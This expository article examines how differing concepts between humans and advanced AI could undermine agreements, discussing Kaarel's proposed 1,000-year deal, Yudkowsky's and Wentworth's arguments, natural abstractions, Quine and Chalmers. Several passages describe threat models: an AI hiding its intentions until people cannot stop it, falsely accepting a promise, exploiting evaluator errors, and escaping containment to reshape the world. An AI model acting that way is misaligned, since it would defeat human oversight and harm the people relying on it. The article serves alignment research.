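# Ontology mismatch between humans and advanced AI as an obstacle to shared agreements and values

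## What an ontology is, and what two parties need in order to agree on terms

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts, or variables, that a mind or model uses to represent the world. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists and how things fall into kinds. An ontology mismatch occurs when a concept in one ontology has no simple equivalent in another. Small mismatches between people are common and mostly harmless. Researchers worry about larger ones between people and advanced AI systems, because people would state their instructions, values and the terms of any agreement in human concepts, while the system might plan using different ones.

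The entry *Ontology* on the forum LessWrong, which Zach Stein-Perlman last edited in 2023, uses chairs as an example. Alice and Bob, two English speakers, each group certain objects under the word "chair". Each has a separate mental grouping, but the two overlap so much that Alice can ask for a chair and predict what Bob will bring.

### Latent variables

Many concepts behave like latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model infers to explain what it observes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives several examples. Someone who rolls a die many times sees only the rolls and infers the die's bias. Someone who sees small patches of a photograph of a bicycle can infer the bicycle's colour from any one of them. The temperature of a gas is also a latent variable, which accounts for what distant parts of the gas have in common. The concept "chair" works similarly,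 since the eye receives only light and the chair is part of the mind's explanation of that light.

Two models can make identical predictions and contain different latent variables. Suppose Alice and Bob watch somebody flip a bent coin. Alice assumes the coin has a fixed probability of landing heads, which she calls its bias. She starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and she updates after each flip. Bob has no notion of bias. He keeps a tally, and after k heads in n flips he gives heads on the next flip a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 7 heads in 10 flips, his rule yields 8/12, or two thirds. Alice averages over all the biases the coin might have and also gets two thirds, and their predictions will match after any other sequence too. But a contract with the clause "replace the coin if its bias exceeds 0.6" refers to a quantity that Alice's model contains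 and Bob's does not.

### Two people, ten animals

People sort ordinary things differently, often without noticing. For example, Alice and Bob may know all the same facts about penguins, but Alice groups penguins with chickens because she sorts animals by ancestry, while Bob groups them with whales because he sorts by way of life.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how common such differences are. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave half of them these ten animals and the other half ten American politicians. Each participant had one target, such as the finch, and judged which of two other items was more similar to it. They did this for 36 pairs, each shown twice. People repeated their earlier answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. But two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. The researchers used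 a statistical model to group participants by their answers and found between 5 and 13 distinct versions of a single animal concept among 100 people, and more for the politicians. Participants also overestimated how often others shared their answers.

This kind of forced choice brings out differences that seldom matter in conversation. The participants would presumably have agreed, with few exceptions, on which of the ten animals are birds. The experiment is good evidence that people differ in how they relate concepts to one another, but weaker evidence that they differ in which objects they apply a word to.

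### Extension

An agreement depends on which objects its words apply to. The extension of a concept is everything the concept applies to, including cases nobody has met yet. Likewise, the bundles in the *Ontology* entry are made up of possible objects, so a chair nobody has built yet is already either inside or outside Alice's bundle.

Two concepts can therefore agree on every case so far and differ on the next. Suppose Alice and Bob have only seen laptops, phones and servers. Alice's concept of a computer covers anything that somebody built to compute, and Bob's covers only electronic devices. They have never disagreed about whether a machine is a computer. Then they visit a laboratory where somebody has grown a computer from living cells. Alice's concept covers it, but Bob's does not. The concepts already differed, but no earlier case had exposed the difference.

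Let A and B be the two extensions and S the set of cases both parties have seen. If the parties have agreed so far, then A ∩ S = B ∩ S, but this puts no constraint on anything outside S. If ten kinds of case remain unseen, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different extensions fit all the evidence.

People do far better than this arithmetic suggests. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that nearly all the work of picking out candidate meanings must happen before a baby hears the word. The LessWrong entry makes a related point in requiring ontologies to be sparse. If Alice and Bob each have a short list of candidate groupings, and the lists are alike, a few chairs are enough to settle which grouping they mean. Two minds with different lists could go a long time without discovering the difference, until an unusual case exposed it. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist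 William Labov's work on cups and bowls, in which people drew the line between the two at different heights and widths and disagreed more about atypical vessels than about typical ones. An agreement that has to last for centuries will have to cover many unusual cases.

### Three forms of mismatch

The mildest form of mismatch is a shifted boundary, where both sides have the same concept but draw its edge in different places. The US Supreme Court once ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, following the word's ordinary meaning rather than the botanical one. Importers and botanists already understood each other, so they only needed a decision about one item, and other items could be decided the same way.

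A missing concept is harder to fix. Bob's tally contains nothing that corresponds to the coin's bias, and rulings on individual coins would not give him the concept. He would have to build it from what his model does contain. An AI could lack a human concept in this way, and people could lack many of the AI's.

The remaining form is a difference in level of detail. Suppose one party describes a gas by its temperature, and the other by the position and velocity of every molecule. The second party can calculate the temperature from its description if it knows which calculation to do. The first party can't work out the positions and velocities from the temperature, because an enormous number of molecular states share the same temperature. If the second party promises to keep a room at 20 degrees, the promise doesn't specify which of those states the room will be in, and the first party might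 have ruled some of them out if it had been able to describe them.

Parties to an agreement do not need identical ontologies. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021), a paper on how speakers coordinate, takes the view that coordination does not require agreement on concepts. It reviews work on how widely speakers of one language vary in their knowledge of words, partly because their expertise varies. A car owner can agree to pay for a new camshaft with only a hazy idea of what a camshaft is. The mechanic knows, and so does any other mechanic the owner might ask to inspect the work. The parties do need a faithful translation, which is a mapping between their concepts where matched concepts apply to the same things, in new cases as well as familiar ones. The car owner gets this translation from a community of experts, most of whom have no stake in the repair. People who deal with an AI far more capable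 than themselves may have no such independent experts to consult.

### The example deal

People usually propose agreements with AI systems for economic reasons. A struggle for control destroys resources that both sides could have used, so if an AI wants something that people can give, a bargain might leave both better off. The AI need not be conscious for this to work. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says the only prerequisite is that AI systems act as if they can make deals. A system can meet this condition by responding reliably to a reward, and still apply the words that state what earns the reward to different things than people do.

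Some proposals concern present-day systems and modest stakes. A much larger one comes from *Honorable AI*, a note on the AI Alignment Forum by a writer who signs as Kaarel. In slightly simplified form, the example deal is this:

> The AI prevents anyone from creating other advanced AI for 1,000 years, disturbs human life as little as possible while doing so, and then leaves with half the universe's resources.

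People would make this offer to an AI of roughly human ability that lives in a closed-off world. If the AI accepts, they connect it to the outside world and stop restricting it, and it may then make itself more capable. If it refuses, it carries on with its life, though people will pause its world before it can break out. The plan depends on finding an AI honourable enough to keep its word. Kaarel calls it a proto-plan, thinks a long human ban on such AI would be better, and knows of no version that anyone could carry out in time.

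The AI makes its promise when it understands about as much as a person does, and may keep it after its mind has become far more powerful. Kaarel guesses that the promise could span more than a million years of the AI's subjective time. The AI's ontology could already differ from the human one when it makes the promise, and then keep changing.

Five terms in the deal need a meaning that both sides share.

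- "Advanced AI attempt" (the note has "AGI attempts", for artificial general intelligence). Kaarel considers asking the AI to destroy all computers instead, which seems to leave less to interpret, and at once has to add exceptions. The AI must spare biological life, must destroy any new biological computer, and must still let people grow smarter if they do so carefully. Another version would have the AI monitor all computation and allow only what is unrelated to AGI, which brings the original question back.
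- "Human". After some centuries of careful self-improvement, some people may resemble nobody alive today. A copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer could count as a human to protect or as an AI to destroy.
- "Disturb as little as possible". Kaarel lists several ways in which an AI might get other AI banned: winning people over in long personal discussions, taking over most jobs and using the wealth to influence politics, building drones, threatening the world with pathogens. Anybody would rank the pathogens last. Ranking the others takes a fairly detailed grasp of what people count as a disturbance, and it isn't obvious that people would agree among themselves.
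- "Equal resources". Two halves of the universe could be equal in mass and unequal in negentropy, roughly the usable order that living and computing consume, which Kaarel mentions as something that might be in finite supply. An AI with better physics might measure resources by a quantity that people have no word for.
- "Promise". On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* points out that promises appear on the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of features found in nearly all cultures, while the keeping of deals with strangers is not universal. Even an AI with a concept of promising might not extend it to people. Kaarel worries, too, that an AI might feel free to say yes without meaning it if it thought the choice unfair.

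More exact wording does not clearly help. Kaarel expects every attempt to make a vague request precise to end up far from the best precise version, while a request as loose as "be nice to us" leaves plenty of room for misreading. Either way, keeping the promise "will require an extraordinary amount of difficult interpretation work", and the AI would have to do that work. Kaarel also suspects that the plan may seem workable only because, when we picture a human making such a promise to aliens, we unknowingly imagine aliens much like us. A human who promised not to meddle with truly alien creatures might keep the promise in some specifically human way that they would find bad. Kaarel thinks this rather implausible. But the human understanding of non-interference has only ever had to work among humans, so there is little evidence either way.

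### Four questions

Whether the example deal could mean the same thing to both sides comes down to four questions.

1. Does a faithful translation exist? The AI's ontology would have to contain some concept, or some combination of concepts, with the same extension as "human" or "disturb".
2. Can the AI find it? People can supply examples and explanations, and 1,024 extensions may fit the examples.
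3. Will the AI act on it? An AI could hold an accurate account of what people mean by "disturb" and still choose its actions by some other concept of its own.
4. Can people check it? They would need to distinguish a faithful translation from one that is right only about the cases they are able to inspect.

Whether either party has a reason to keep its word is a separate question. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, another page on the same book's website, argues that people cannot tell an AI that will honour a deal from one that only accepts it, so they will treat both alike, and an AI with inhumane wants gains nothing by following through. This problem would arise even if the two parties shared every concept. If their concepts differed, an AI that fully intended to keep its word could still spend 1,000 years destroying the wrong machines.

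The two problems do overlap when people try to check whether the AI has kept the deal. If they cannot tell what the AI means by "advanced AI attempt", they cannot distinguish a breach from an honest difference in how the two sides understand the terms, so they cannot reward the AI for keeping the deal.

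## The argument that an advanced AI will not think in human concepts

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, Yudkowsky claims that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, partly because its workings consist of billions of unlabelled numbers. But Yudkowsky expected that even somebody who could see what the numbers represented would find very little that translates into human thought. If an AI like that accepted the example deal, its ontology might contain nothing that corresponds to "human" or "disturb".

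Item 33 is a few lines long and mostly asserts its conclusion, but two other items on the list give it some support. According to item 32, words record only the surface of human thinking, so a system trained on words is not trained on the thinking underneath. According to item 21, reality corrects false beliefs in a way that it does not correct goals. A system with a wrong belief about electrons will eventually make a bad prediction, and training can then fix the belief. Training does not similarly correct a goal that fits every training case but goes wrong elsewhere.

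*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, gives more general reasons. There may be many ways to divide the world into concepts, and which one a mind uses depends on its needs and how it is built. Unfamiliar concepts may also work better, so a system that has to answer hard scientific questions would benefit from inventing new physics or mathematics. If the world is very different from the human picture of it, a mind will move away from that picture as its model improves. However, new concepts take computing power to develop and use. For example, calculating a cannonball's path takes far less computation with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics. According to the essay, the extra computation should matter less as systems become more capable.

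### Which concepts would differ most

Yudkowsky gave a more graded view in 2024, in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post by John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*. In the post, Wentworth tried to identify the one belief that accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI, and settled on whether AIs will share human concepts.

Yudkowsky replied that he expects some noticeable agreement on concepts that serve only to predict the natural world. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts of action, which concern what a thing lets somebody do. A staircase is a way up only for a body that can climb it. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. Ease is not a feature of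 the environment, and an AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no use for the concept. It might instead record how well a problem yields to each of seven kinds of method, and none of those records would match what people call easy.

He considers both human values and corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct or shut down a system, heavily reflective. Another participant explained that values might be reflective because much of what people ultimately want concerns their own states, such as pain and delight, or control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue in the world has a goal that barely refers to the robot itself.

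The line between reflective and ordinary concepts is not very clear. One participant listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective, but someone else objected to "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple were never married, while other people would say they were.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, the Chicago essay, divides concepts differently, and the two gradings conflict over physics. It puts the risk in theoretical concepts, because better ones keep replacing them. People today have different concepts of fundamental physics from the ancient Greeks, but much the same concept of a dog. There may be no better way to pick out dogs reliably than by the features people use. "Electron" is a theoretical concept, so on this view it could be replaced. The two views are compatible if an AI with deeper physics keeps a concept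 that covers exactly the electrons, much as engineers still use classical mechanics. Its main concepts could still be ones that people lack. The essay also discusses concepts that make sense only within some activity, such as the pawn in chess, and predicts that an AI will invent many of these for activities that people have never thought of.

This leaves the status of "equal resources" in the example deal uncertain. Because it is a matter of physics, it is relatively safe on Yudkowsky's grading but relatively unsafe on the other. "Disturb as little as possible" is reflective almost by definition, since what counts as a disturbance depends on what people mind. "Human" seems to fall in between. Anyone with a camera can pick out the people alive today, so for this purpose the concept resembles "apple". But whether a computer copy of someone's mind is human depends much more on what people care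 about in one another.

### Wentworth's reconstruction

Wentworth doubts that AI concepts will be that alien, but he thinks disaster would be nearly certain if they were. His post gives a deliberately oversimplified version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals with far more than human ability. After that, people will have almost no bargaining power, and their fate will depend on what the systems aim at.
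2. These systems will have ontologies so alien that no faithful translation of human concepts into them exists. For example, the translation might be too long to fit inside the system.
3. Nobody can then give such a system human values, or get it to follow instructions as people mean them, because nothing in the system represents what people mean. Corrigibility fails too, unless it happens to be simple enough to survive translation. Tools for inspecting the system find only rough correlations, which break down in new situations.
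4. The mismatch grows as the systems become more powerful.
5. Whatever goal a system does have will match human wishes only under familiar conditions. When the system changes the world enough to leave those conditions behind, the match fails and people die.

A capable system would also foresee this divergence, which would give it a reason to hide its long-term intentions until people could no longer stop it.

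The argument oversimplifies mostly in its second premise. Wentworth says it is more realistic to expect that a faithful translation exists but is long when written in the AI's own terms. Instilling it would then take very high precision. He leaves the details for another discussion, but a rough count shows why length matters. Suppose a definition of "human" in the AI's terms comes down to n yes-or-no choices. This gives 2ⁿ possible definitions, and each labelled example can, at best, rule out half of those that remain. Ten perfectly chosen examples are therefore enough if n is 10, but people need at least 10 million if n is 10 million.

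In practice, people would need many more examples. A perfectly chosen example splits the remaining definitions evenly, and people can't find it without knowing what those definitions are. Every plausible definition agrees on most of the examples they could easily supply, such as ordinary people and animals. A learner that prefers short definitions would also tend to settle on a short one that fits the examples before it reached the long, correct one.

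More careful training or drafting will not help if human concepts cannot be translated into the AI's. If a translation exists but is long, better methods for conveying it could help, and an approximate translation might be good enough for an AI that never seeks out cases where the approximate and exact definitions give different answers.

### "Human" in the example deal

The deal is partly meant to get around the first premise, since people make their offer while they still have something to bargain with. But most interpretation of the terms comes later, when the AI's concepts may have changed.

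Suppose the AI is honest, and when it makes the promise, its concept of a human covers everyone alive and nothing else. It then compares many ways to prevent advanced AI and picks the one that causes the least disturbance, as it understands those words. If its concept of a human depends on patterns of conversation and behaviour, low-power simulations of people would also count as human, and nothing need ever disturb them. Wentworth describes a similar outcome for an AI whose goal is to keep humans around. It would keep whatever fits its own concept of "humans" and replace the originals with something that uses fewer resources.

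The AI could also make the opposite error and mistake people who have enhanced their own minds for the advanced AI it promised to prevent.

Cases like these might be a tiny fraction of the situations the AI could bring about, so it would seldom reach them if it chose plans at random. But a search for the least disturbance will tend to find them, because a plan can score unusually well by exploiting a difference between the AI's concept and the human one. The danger therefore depends on how hard the AI searches as well as on how much the two concepts differ.

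Keeping a promise takes less understanding of human concepts than pursuing a goal. An AI needs to know what a human is if it wants humans to exist, but if it only promised to go away and never touch the Earth, it would leave people undisturbed under almost any definition. Much of the problem with "human" would disappear if the deal required only that. But the deal also requires the AI to police computing among people for 1,000 years, which it can't do without deciding who the people are.

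In the second version of the argument, the AI could in principle represent the human concept exactly. But even if people gave it everyone alive as examples, the examples would still fit many definitions that differ on whether uploaded minds count.

### Why different minds might share concepts

The main opposing view is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Chan, Lang and Jenner summarise it in *Natural Abstractions* as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes an abstraction as a fairly compact summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction. Wentworth thinks that if the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into a powerful AI's ontology.

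His standard example is a gas in a box. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) explains why even a superintelligence could not do without temperature by tracking every molecule. Any real observer starts with some uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, and each collision multiplies it. The uncertainty grows exponentially, so after a short time everything the observer knew about individual molecules is useless for prediction. Only the total energy (or equivalently the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. This holds for an alien or a superintelligence as much as for a person, because it follows from the behaviour of the gas.

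The argument is convincing for gases but harder to extend to "human" or "disturb", since nobody has identified a physical process that erases everything about a person except what people care about. Wentworth and Lorell have proved theorems about when two models must share a concept, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* leaves much open, including how minds represent the information they share. One reader replied that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. This resembles Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts.

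A much older argument starts from the limits that all minds face. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that people could talk with aliens, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate. He reasoned that every mind has limited time, space and materials, and needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage them. His "sparseness principle" adds that when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical, because there are so few simple processes.

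Minsky had some evidence from an experiment with Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine all possible Turing machines, beginning with the simplest, and got through a few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in effect, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary counting many times before it found anything that merely resembled counting.

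Even a small change to arithmetic also breaks the rest of it. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would equal zero, 4 plus 5 would equal 3, and the system would no longer work for keeping track of real things. Two minds that both have something like arithmetic therefore almost certainly have the same arithmetic.

This is reassuring about "half" and "1,000 years" in the example deal. Minsky also thought that aliens would probably share basic ideas about utility, which would help in arranging trade. But he called his arguments "very weak", accepted that minds far beyond ours might be impossible to talk to, and expected sparseness to fail for complicated things that can vary in many ways. He also warned against using introspection to decide which concepts are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy only because complex machinery in the brain controls it, and recognising a human, which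 also feels easy, may be equally complicated.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, takes an intermediate position, arguing by analogy with evolution that minds should converge on a concept when they learn from similar data under similar pressures. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs separately evolved much the same shape because they all had to move quickly through water. But that shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look completely different. Agreement between minds may likewise fail if the architecture changes or a system optimises hard. For example, an image classifier can agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, then label one a toaster after a change that people barely notice.

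On this view, almost any alien would have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects, and one trained on human data would probably also have concepts of apples, money and promises. An AI that learned from human writing therefore shares more human concepts than Minsky's aliens would, but this may not last. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that current models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. A later AI with its own instruments might have less reason to keep those concepts.

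Alignment researchers have disagreed about this argument from the start. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team reviewed Yudkowsky's list, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports that item 33 was one of the more controversial. One member agreed with it for highly intelligent AI, another disagreed because the natural abstraction hypothesis seemed likely to be true, and others thought it was unclear.

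### What predicting people requires

Even if minds do not converge in general, an AI that deals with people has to predict them, and what people do depends on their concepts. To forecast whether a court will protect a computer copy of a dead man's mind, it helps to know what the judges mean by "human". A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post argued that the same applies to values. People behave enough like agents with goals that the most efficient way to predict them is to represent the goals, so a model that predicts people efficiently should contain their values fairly explicitly. It might even contain values that people have not yet put into words, because these could help predict what people do, as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict her students' mistakes.

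This prediction argument also addresses part of Yudkowsky's worry about reflective concepts. The concept "easy to understand" depends on the mind that uses it, but whether something is easy for Alice to understand is a fact about Alice. An AI can learn that from her behaviour, as it learns other facts about her, without having a similar concept for its own thinking.

An AI can have a concept in two ways. A native concept is one the AI uses in its own predictions and plans, and a modelled concept is its representation of a concept that somebody else uses. A historian of medicine may know which patients a doctor in 1600 would have called choleric, but would never treat anybody on that basis. "Choleric" was a native concept for the doctor but is only a modelled one for the historian. Similarly, "human" might be only a modelled concept for an AI.

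The prediction argument makes it likely, but does not prove, that a capable AI will have modelled versions of many human concepts. Wentworth answered it by imagining an AI that represents the whole world as quantum fields. This AI could predict every word people say, because its model would contain simulations of them, but "human" would not be one of its variables. Anyone instructing it would have to specify the instruction in terms of quantum fields. In the smaller example of the bent coin, Bob's tally predicts the coin exactly as well as Alice's model does, but it has no variable for the coin's bias.

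No real computer could run the quantum model, though, and Wentworth doesn't expect advanced AI to work that way. Real systems, like Minsky's aliens, have to use limited resources efficiently. If an AI has to predict billions of people with limited computing power, variables that correspond to their concepts are probably among the most efficient it can use.

An AI's model of a human concept may still be wrong in cases that never came up in training. Item 20 of MIRI's list points out that people make systematic errors when they judge an AI's work, and that whatever best predicts their answers will predict the errors too. A system that learned "human" from people's answers might have learned "what people would call human if somebody showed it to them", which includes a robot good enough to fool them. When a person is present, the AI can at least check its prediction of what they will accept.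 But if it meets a new kind of being in year 700 of the deal, it may have to judge what the long-dead signatories would have said. It can't check that judgement with them, so the result depends entirely on how it extends their concept.

An AI can use a human concept to predict people without thinking in that concept itself. Modelling a concept also leaves open whether the AI will act on it. The participant who made the argument about values saw little reason to expect an AI's representation of human values to shape its own values in a way people would like.

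Even with these limits, the strong version of Wentworth's second premise is hard to defend. If an AI with limited resources can tell, for any case described to it, whether people would call the thing human, then "whatever people would call human" is already at least an approximate translation, and it fits inside the system. An AI that could not do even this would struggle to learn science from human books or manipulate people, and would be less dangerous for a while. The version with a long translation is easier to defend. The AI could have the right concept along with a great many similar ones, and people would have to get it to use the right one.

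### The two positions since 2024

In June 2024 Wentworth gave a probability of "maybe about 10-20%" that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts. He thought a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that case, which implies an overall risk of at least 10 to 20%. He presents the estimate as a personal judgement, without deriving it.

Yudkowsky's comment the following day was milder than item 33. Another reader pointed out that some agreement about electrons is a long way from "utterly alien", but Yudkowsky did not say that he had changed his mind. He guessed that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that current training methods can reliably point an AI at any target, even one with a short translation. Wentworth replied that he shares this doubt and that his hopes rest on other techniques. A central premise of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky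 and Nate Soares, is that AIs will end up with strange, alien drives, but an AI with such drives could still understand people perfectly well.

Wentworth returned to the exchange about a year and a half later. He gave no new probability, but he agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. He thought, without much confidence, that the concept might still be a natural one for any mind that has to predict people, in which case researchers could use the AI's modelled version. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility is not really reflective. He would first want a powerful AI to do hard science and engineering, which should need few reflective concepts. The example deal cannot avoid such concepts in this way, because an AI cannot disturb people as little as possible without some concept of what disturbs them.

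## Whether a correct translation exists at all

An AI can find a faithful translation of the example deal only if one exists. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that faithful translations always exist, even between two human languages. The clause "disturb human life as little as possible" is a good test of their arguments, because it governs nearly everything the AI may do during the 1,000 years.

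### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, W. V. O. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who arrives among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions and finds that people agree to it exactly when a rabbit is in view. That is good evidence for translating the whole remark as "There's a rabbit". But the word "gavagai" might instead apply to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to the attached parts of a rabbit, and people would still say it on exactly the same occasions.

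Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of the rabbit and at part of it. The linguist could ask "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", but would first have to decide which local expression means "is the same as". If that expression instead means "is a stage of the same animal as", the answers fit rabbit stages just as well. The linguist can always keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translation of others.

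Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference. In "Ontological Relativity", a lecture from 1968, Quine extended it to a speaker's own language, and argued that a word has a definite reference only relative to some other language that one takes for granted. He later made the point with mappings he called proxy functions. One such function pairs every object with a different object, and no two objects share a partner. If each name now refers to the partner of whatever it used to name, and each predicate applies to the partners of the things it used to cover, then "Alice is asleep" means that Alice's partner is the partner of something asleep, which is true exactly when Alice is asleep. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too, so nothing people say can show which scheme they are using.

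This doesn't harm the example deal. An AI that took "human" to apply to human stages, and adjusted all its other words to match, would behave exactly like one that took it to apply to humans. It would go wrong only if it adjusted one word and left the others alone. It might reason, for instance, that every human stage ends within a moment, so nobody loses anything if no more follow. That is an ordinary mistranslation, and it would show up in whole sentences that people reject.

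### Whole sentences

Quine's thesis about whole sentences, the indeterminacy of translation, would be a more serious problem. In a 1990 passage that EncycloSearch quotes, he called it the stronger and more controversial of his claims.

1. The linguist can translate remarks that depend on what is in view, like "Gavagai", and words such as "not" and "and". The linguist can also find out which sentences people accept whatever happens.
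2. Most sentences are of neither kind. To translate them, the linguist divides speech into words and guesses an equivalent for each.
3. Many different sets of guesses fit all of this evidence, and would still fit if the linguist knew everything that every speaker is disposed to say.
4. Some of these sets give incompatible translations of the same sentence. One might even make it true and another false.
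5. No fact therefore makes one set right and the others wrong.

The fifth step depends on Quine's view that there is nothing to meaning beyond people's dispositions to speak. Someone who thinks the workings of the brain also help fix meaning could accept the first four steps without accepting the fifth. The third step is also open to doubt. Quine gave no pair of rival translations for a real language, because producing one would mean translating the whole language a second time from scratch. Linguists also prefer to match short words to conspicuous whole objects, which would rule out many rivals. Quine replied that this preference is a sensible working habit, not a law about how people speak. Wentworth and Lorell take a different approach, with theorems that guarantee, under stated conditions, that two models share certain latent variables.

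The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes the rabbit argument from one that starts with science. Two incompatible theories may fit every possible observation, and a single theoretical statement has observable consequences only in combination with many others. So a translator who understands all of a physicist's observation reports may still be free to attribute either theory to her. For example, nobody could tell from Alice's predictions alone whether she believes the bent coin has a bias.

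Quine did allow the linguist a lot of evidence, including how people would respond to things they will never meet. He illustrated this with an American coin that had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice and an expert both believe that every "Indian nickel" is a "buffalo nickel". If they examined a coin with the Indian's head but a different design on the back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, and the expert that somebody had forged it. For Quine, the novice's possible response is enough to make the two terms differ for the novice now, even if nobody ever makes such a coin.

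By the same standard, the word "disturb" already covers many cases that nobody has seen. If people would call a nightly patrol of drones a disturbance once they heard it, the clause forbids needless patrols from the day they sign it. The AI may not know how people would react, but this is a gap in its knowledge of people, which it could fill by learning more about them.

This is harder to say if the AI quietly arranges which books a million teenagers come across, so that few of them grow up wanting to build advanced AI, and nobody ever notices. People can't respond to this event as they would to a passing rabbit, because it would no longer be the same kind of event if they knew about it. They could only judge a description of it. Rival translations of "disturb" might agree about drones but still disagree about the books.

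### Evidence from inside the AI

Quine's linguist can only watch and listen. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed a version of the problem in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to AI systems. Nobody knows every physical fact about a real person, but researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the computation inside an AI.

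Chalmers's long-term aim is to keep a running record of an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes, which he calls thought logging. One entry for a chess program might be "Goal: I win this game", and the next might record a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active even in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". The log would also have to record the attitude, because a system that represents "people are disturbed" could believe it, have it as a goal, or only be supposing it for the sake of argument.

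Writing the log requires a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Most such theories use an information principle, a use principle, or both. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so a unit that is active when cats are present represents cats. On the use principle, a state represents whatever it causes the system to deal with, so if amplifying the unit makes the system look for cats, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats.

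The principles can give different answers for "disturb". Suppose one state inside the AI is active whenever people would complain, but the AI uses a different state to compare its plans, and that state tracks how far people's movements depart from their usual routes. The AI represents disturbance as people understand it if we go by correlation, but the state that guides its plans represents something else. This is the difference between a modelled and a native concept, and it might be visible in the AI's workings even if nothing the AI said revealed it.

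Chalmers does not claim that anyone can yet settle such questions in general. Philosophers widely doubt that either principle is enough on its own. Correlation works poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open. Some of an AI's thoughts might also have no equivalent in any human language. The log would then need new notation and might still record them imperfectly. Chalmers expects the research to take decades.

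Quine also considered inner evidence, and granted that a bilingual speaker might have a private scheme of translation in the nerves. But another bilingual could have an incompatible scheme and speak both languages in the same way. On this view, inner evidence shows which translation a speaker uses but doesn't make that translation correct. That would be enough for people who sign the example deal, because they want to know what the AI will count as a disturbance. They could learn this from a record of the scheme it actually uses, whether or not philosophers agreed that the scheme was uniquely right.

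### Consistent concepts that nobody uses

Rival translations need concepts that fit past usage and then depart from it, and such concepts are easy to construct. The best-known example is "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in the 1950s. A thing is grue if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who expects all emeralds to be grue expects the ones first examined after that date to be blue.

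Logic alone does not favor "green" over "grue", even though the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman made this point with a companion concept, "bleen", which covers blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen if not". Each pair, "green" and "blue" or "grue" and "bleen", looks complicated when defined in terms of the other.

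Eli Hirsch's example is the "incar", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* traces to his work of 1976 and 1982. *What is Conservatism?* (deRosset 2019) explains that an incar consists of whatever part of a car is inside a garage. It begins to exist when the tip of the bumper enters, grows as the car moves in, shrinks as the car leaves, and ceases to exist when the last bit is outside. Someone who thought in terms of incars would make no mistakes about where any piece of metal was. But an AI that promised never to destroy an incar would have to stop any car in a garage from fully leaving it.

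Philosophers disagree about whether incars exist. Korman (2016) argues in *Objects* that they don't, while some of his opponents hold that there is an object for every such definition, however odd. The owner of the locked-in car has the same problem on either view, because an AI can sort the world by a concept even if philosophers reject the objects it describes.

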